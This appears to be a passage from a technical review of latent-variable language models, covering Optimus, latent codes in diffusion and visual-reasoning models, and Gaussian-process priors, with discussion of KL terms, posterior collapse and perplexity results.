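With this decoder, additional information in the code is of little use. When λ rose from 0.05 to 0.5 on the Penn Treebank, the KL term grew by 10.8 nats and the reconstruction loss fell by 5.3. On SNLI, the KL term grew by 12.4 nats and the loss fell by 7.0. Each extra nat in the code therefore reduced the reconstruction loss by about half a nat, well below the one nat needed to offset the larger KL term.

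The decoder in Optimus responds to the code, so adding and subtracting codes can edit sentences. Subtracting the code for "a girl makes a silly face" from the code for "two soccer players are playing soccer", then adding the difference to the code for "a boy is taking a bath", produced "two baseball players are at the baseball diamond". The edit changed the number of people and the topic, but it also discarded nearly everything in the original sentence. On the Yelp sentiment data, a second model produced codes for a requested sentiment, and 99.8% of the reviews generated from them had that sentiment.

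Optimus's strongest results for language understanding don't use the latent code. They come from a linear classifier that receives the frozen encoder's 768-number state at the [CLS] marker, from which the model computes the code. The average score on nine standard tasks was 0.607 for Optimus, 0.569 for a version pretrained without the KL term and 0.531 for BERT. After full fine-tuning the difference nearly disappeared (0.798 against 0.793).

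Optimus remains the usual reference point. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) names it as a representative model and notes that most Transformer VAEs still use a Gaussian prior. The paper's description of the latent code as holding all the essential information needed to generate a sentence is an overstatement for Optimus at λ = 0.5, where the decoder still needs 81 nats to specify a Penn Treebank sentence given the code.

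### Codes in diffusion and reasoning models

Some recent language models generate text by diffusion. They start from a fully masked passage and fill in words over several steps, in any order. At each step, these models usually predict the masked words independently of one another, so words filled in together may not fit. *Variational Autoencoding Discrete Diffusion with Enhanced Dimensional Correlations Modeling* (2025) adds a Gaussian latent variable, trained as in a VAE, to coordinate them. The decoder sees the words already filled in, so it can rely on them instead of the latent code, much as an autoregressive decoder can rely on the preceding words.

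*E-MoE* (2026) measured how much this model, called VADD, used its latent variable on a benchmark of news sentences. The KL term fell to about 0.14 nats per token during annealing and stayed there, which *E-MoE* describes as close to collapse. The paper's model replaces the Gaussian with a discrete choice of which expert sub-networks process the text. Its KL term settled at about 0.65 nats per token without warm-up, and its reconstruction loss was lower than VADD's.

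In a 128-token passage, 0.14 nats per token is about 18 nats in total, three times the KL term of the best VAE on Yahoo. A masked decoder can gain more from a latent code than an LSTM can, so 18 nats may still be too few. Neither total separates information from mismatch with the prior.

Models other than VAEs can also ignore latent codes. Some image-and-text models generate a sequence of vectors, called latent tokens, before they answer a question about a picture. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such methods and found that the latent tokens had little effect on the answers. During training, the model received reference versions of these tokens, which did little to help it predict the answer, so it learned to bypass them. The tokens the models generated themselves were also nearly identical to one another. When the model was fine-tuned on a dataset in which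 the tokens did help, it relied on them. No KL term is involved here, so a strong network can learn to ignore an input that adds nothing to what it already has, even without a penalty on information.

A direct test of whether a decoder uses the latent code is to give it another sentence's code and leave the earlier words unchanged. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) applied this test to a text VAE on the Penn Treebank. Under a strong KL penalty, the swap barely changed the predicted word probabilities. With free bits, the code held more information about the sentence and the swap had a larger effect. The test needs no likelihood estimate and works for any decoder, pretrained or not.

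### Moving the sequence into the latent space

The opposite design removes the earlier words from the decoder's input, as Bowman's inputless decoder did, and relies on the latent variables to capture the dependencies between words. One code per sentence is too small for that, so these models use a sequence of codes.

In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small VAE converts each group of four tokens into a single 128-dimensional vector and back, without using the surrounding text. A Transformer then learns to predict the next vector from the previous ones, so it needs a quarter as many steps.

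Some latent dimensions collapsed to the prior even in Shao and colleagues' autoencoder, whose decoder doesn't see earlier tokens. These dimensions carried only noise, which disrupted the training of the Transformer that had to predict them. Decoder strength can't explain this collapse, since the decoder has no history to rely on. A more likely cause is that the code had more dimensions than it needed, because an autoencoder without noise could reconstruct four tokens with over 99.9% accuracy from only ten dimensions. Shao and colleagues set a KL floor of 0.5 nats per dimension and a KL weight of 0.001. They also applied dropout to the code and masked 15% of the input tokens. Reconstruction accuracy stayed above 99.9% with an encoder standard deviation of about 0.3.

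That standard deviation implies a large mismatch with the prior. Even with a mean of zero, each dimension has a KL term of 0.75 nats, or 96 nats for the whole code. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 can hold at most 50 nats, so at least 46 nats of the KL must come from mismatch between the pooled codes and the Gaussian prior. This would spoil generation in an ordinary VAE, but it does less harm here because the Transformer supplies the codes in place of the prior.

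The model gives no explicit probability for a text, so nobody can compute its perplexity. Shao and colleagues introduce a score based on samples from the model, and report quality comparable to that of strong token-based models with less computation. That score is not available for the other latent-variable models in this section.

Ruffenach (2025), in *Latent Autoregression via Gaussian-Process Priors in Variational Autoencoders*, goes further and replaces the learned sequence model with a formula. Every token has its own code, and the prior is a Gaussian process, which makes all the codes jointly Gaussian with a correlation that fades with distance. The prior factorises like an autoregressive model:

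p(z₁, …, z_T) = ∏ₜ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Each factor is a Gaussian with an exact formula. If neighbouring codes have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the first code is 1, the second has mean 0.9 and variance 0.19. To generate text, the model draws the codes in order, and the decoder then produces all the words at once. The only parts of the prior specific to language are a few learned settings, such as how fast the correlation fades.

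On WikiText-2, a small corpus of Wikipedia articles, the KL term settled at about 12 nats per token. With an independent Gaussian prior in place of the correlated one, it fell to about 3, which Ruffenach calls partial latent collapse. Collapse accounts for only part of that fall. Because the encoder treats the codes as independent, the correlated prior sets a minimum for the KL term, as in the δ-VAE, and the independent prior removes it.

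A KL term of 12 nats is also a sign of trouble, since it exceeds the 10.8 nats needed to specify any token in GPT-2's vocabulary without a model. Training caps the KL penalty at 12 nats. Above the cap the penalty is constant, so it no longer pushes the KL term down. This is the reverse of free bits, which set a floor, and a KL term at the cap is no better evidence of useful information than one at the floor.

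### What the ablation found

*Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (Ruffenach, 2025) compares the correlated prior with an independent prior and with a small Transformer that predicts tokens autoregressively. All three were trained on blocks of 64 tokens, and GPT-2 scored the text they generated.

| Model | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Rare tokens | Repeated token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
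| Correlated codes | 162,608 | 86% | 0% |
| Independent codes | 284,634 | 94% | 0% |
| Transformer | 109 | 11% | 25% |

*Continuations of 64 tokens after training on WikiText-103. Rare tokens are those to which GPT-2 gives a probability below 1 in 10,000.*

Correlated codes produced more plausible text than independent ones, but both did very badly. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a perplexity of about 50,000, and GPT-2's perplexity on this text was higher than that. On WikiText-2, the advantage of correlated codes shrank from about 55-fold at 32 tokens to 1.2-fold at 512.

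Ruffenach argues that GPT-2 is biased towards text from other autoregressive models. But GPT-2 scores only the words, and it gives low perplexities to human writing, which no such model produced. The objection does hold in one respect, because repetitive text is easy to predict. On WikiText-2, the Transformer fell into loops from 32 tokens on and still received low perplexities. A perplexity above 100,000 is still strong evidence that text is bad, even though a low one doesn't prove that it is good.

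The correlated version's gain was in stability over long passages. On WikiText-2, every sample from the independent version ended in a repeating loop at 2,048 and 3,072 tokens, and none from the correlated version did. Ruffenach calls this looping "collapse", but it is a different failure from posterior collapse. The Transformer's early looping is weak evidence about Transformers in general, because this one was small and trained only briefly.

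The latent models' own perplexities look much better, between 2 and 4, but they measure reconstruction, because the decoder receives codes computed from the text it is scoring. Ruffenach warns against comparing these figures with a Transformer's. Adding the KL term gives a fairer comparison. On WikiText-2 the reconstruction loss was 0.8 nats per token and the KL term at least 8, so the bound on perplexity is no better than about 6,700, compared with the Transformer's exact perplexity of 24. The latent model's true perplexity could be lower than the bound, but neither paper estimates it.

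The parallel decoder didn't make generation faster either. In the first paper, the latent model generated about 9,000 tokens per second, compared with 15,700 for the Transformer, and the computation for the Gaussian process grows at least with the square of the length. All the results in that paper come from single runs.

No single measure has been reported for all of these models. Optimus was evaluated by estimated likelihood on four sentence corpora, the model of Shao and colleagues only by its sample-based score, and the Gaussian-process models by GPT-2 scores of continuations 32 to 3,072 tokens long. The swap test would work on all of them with little change, but results exist only for the small Penn Treebank VAE.
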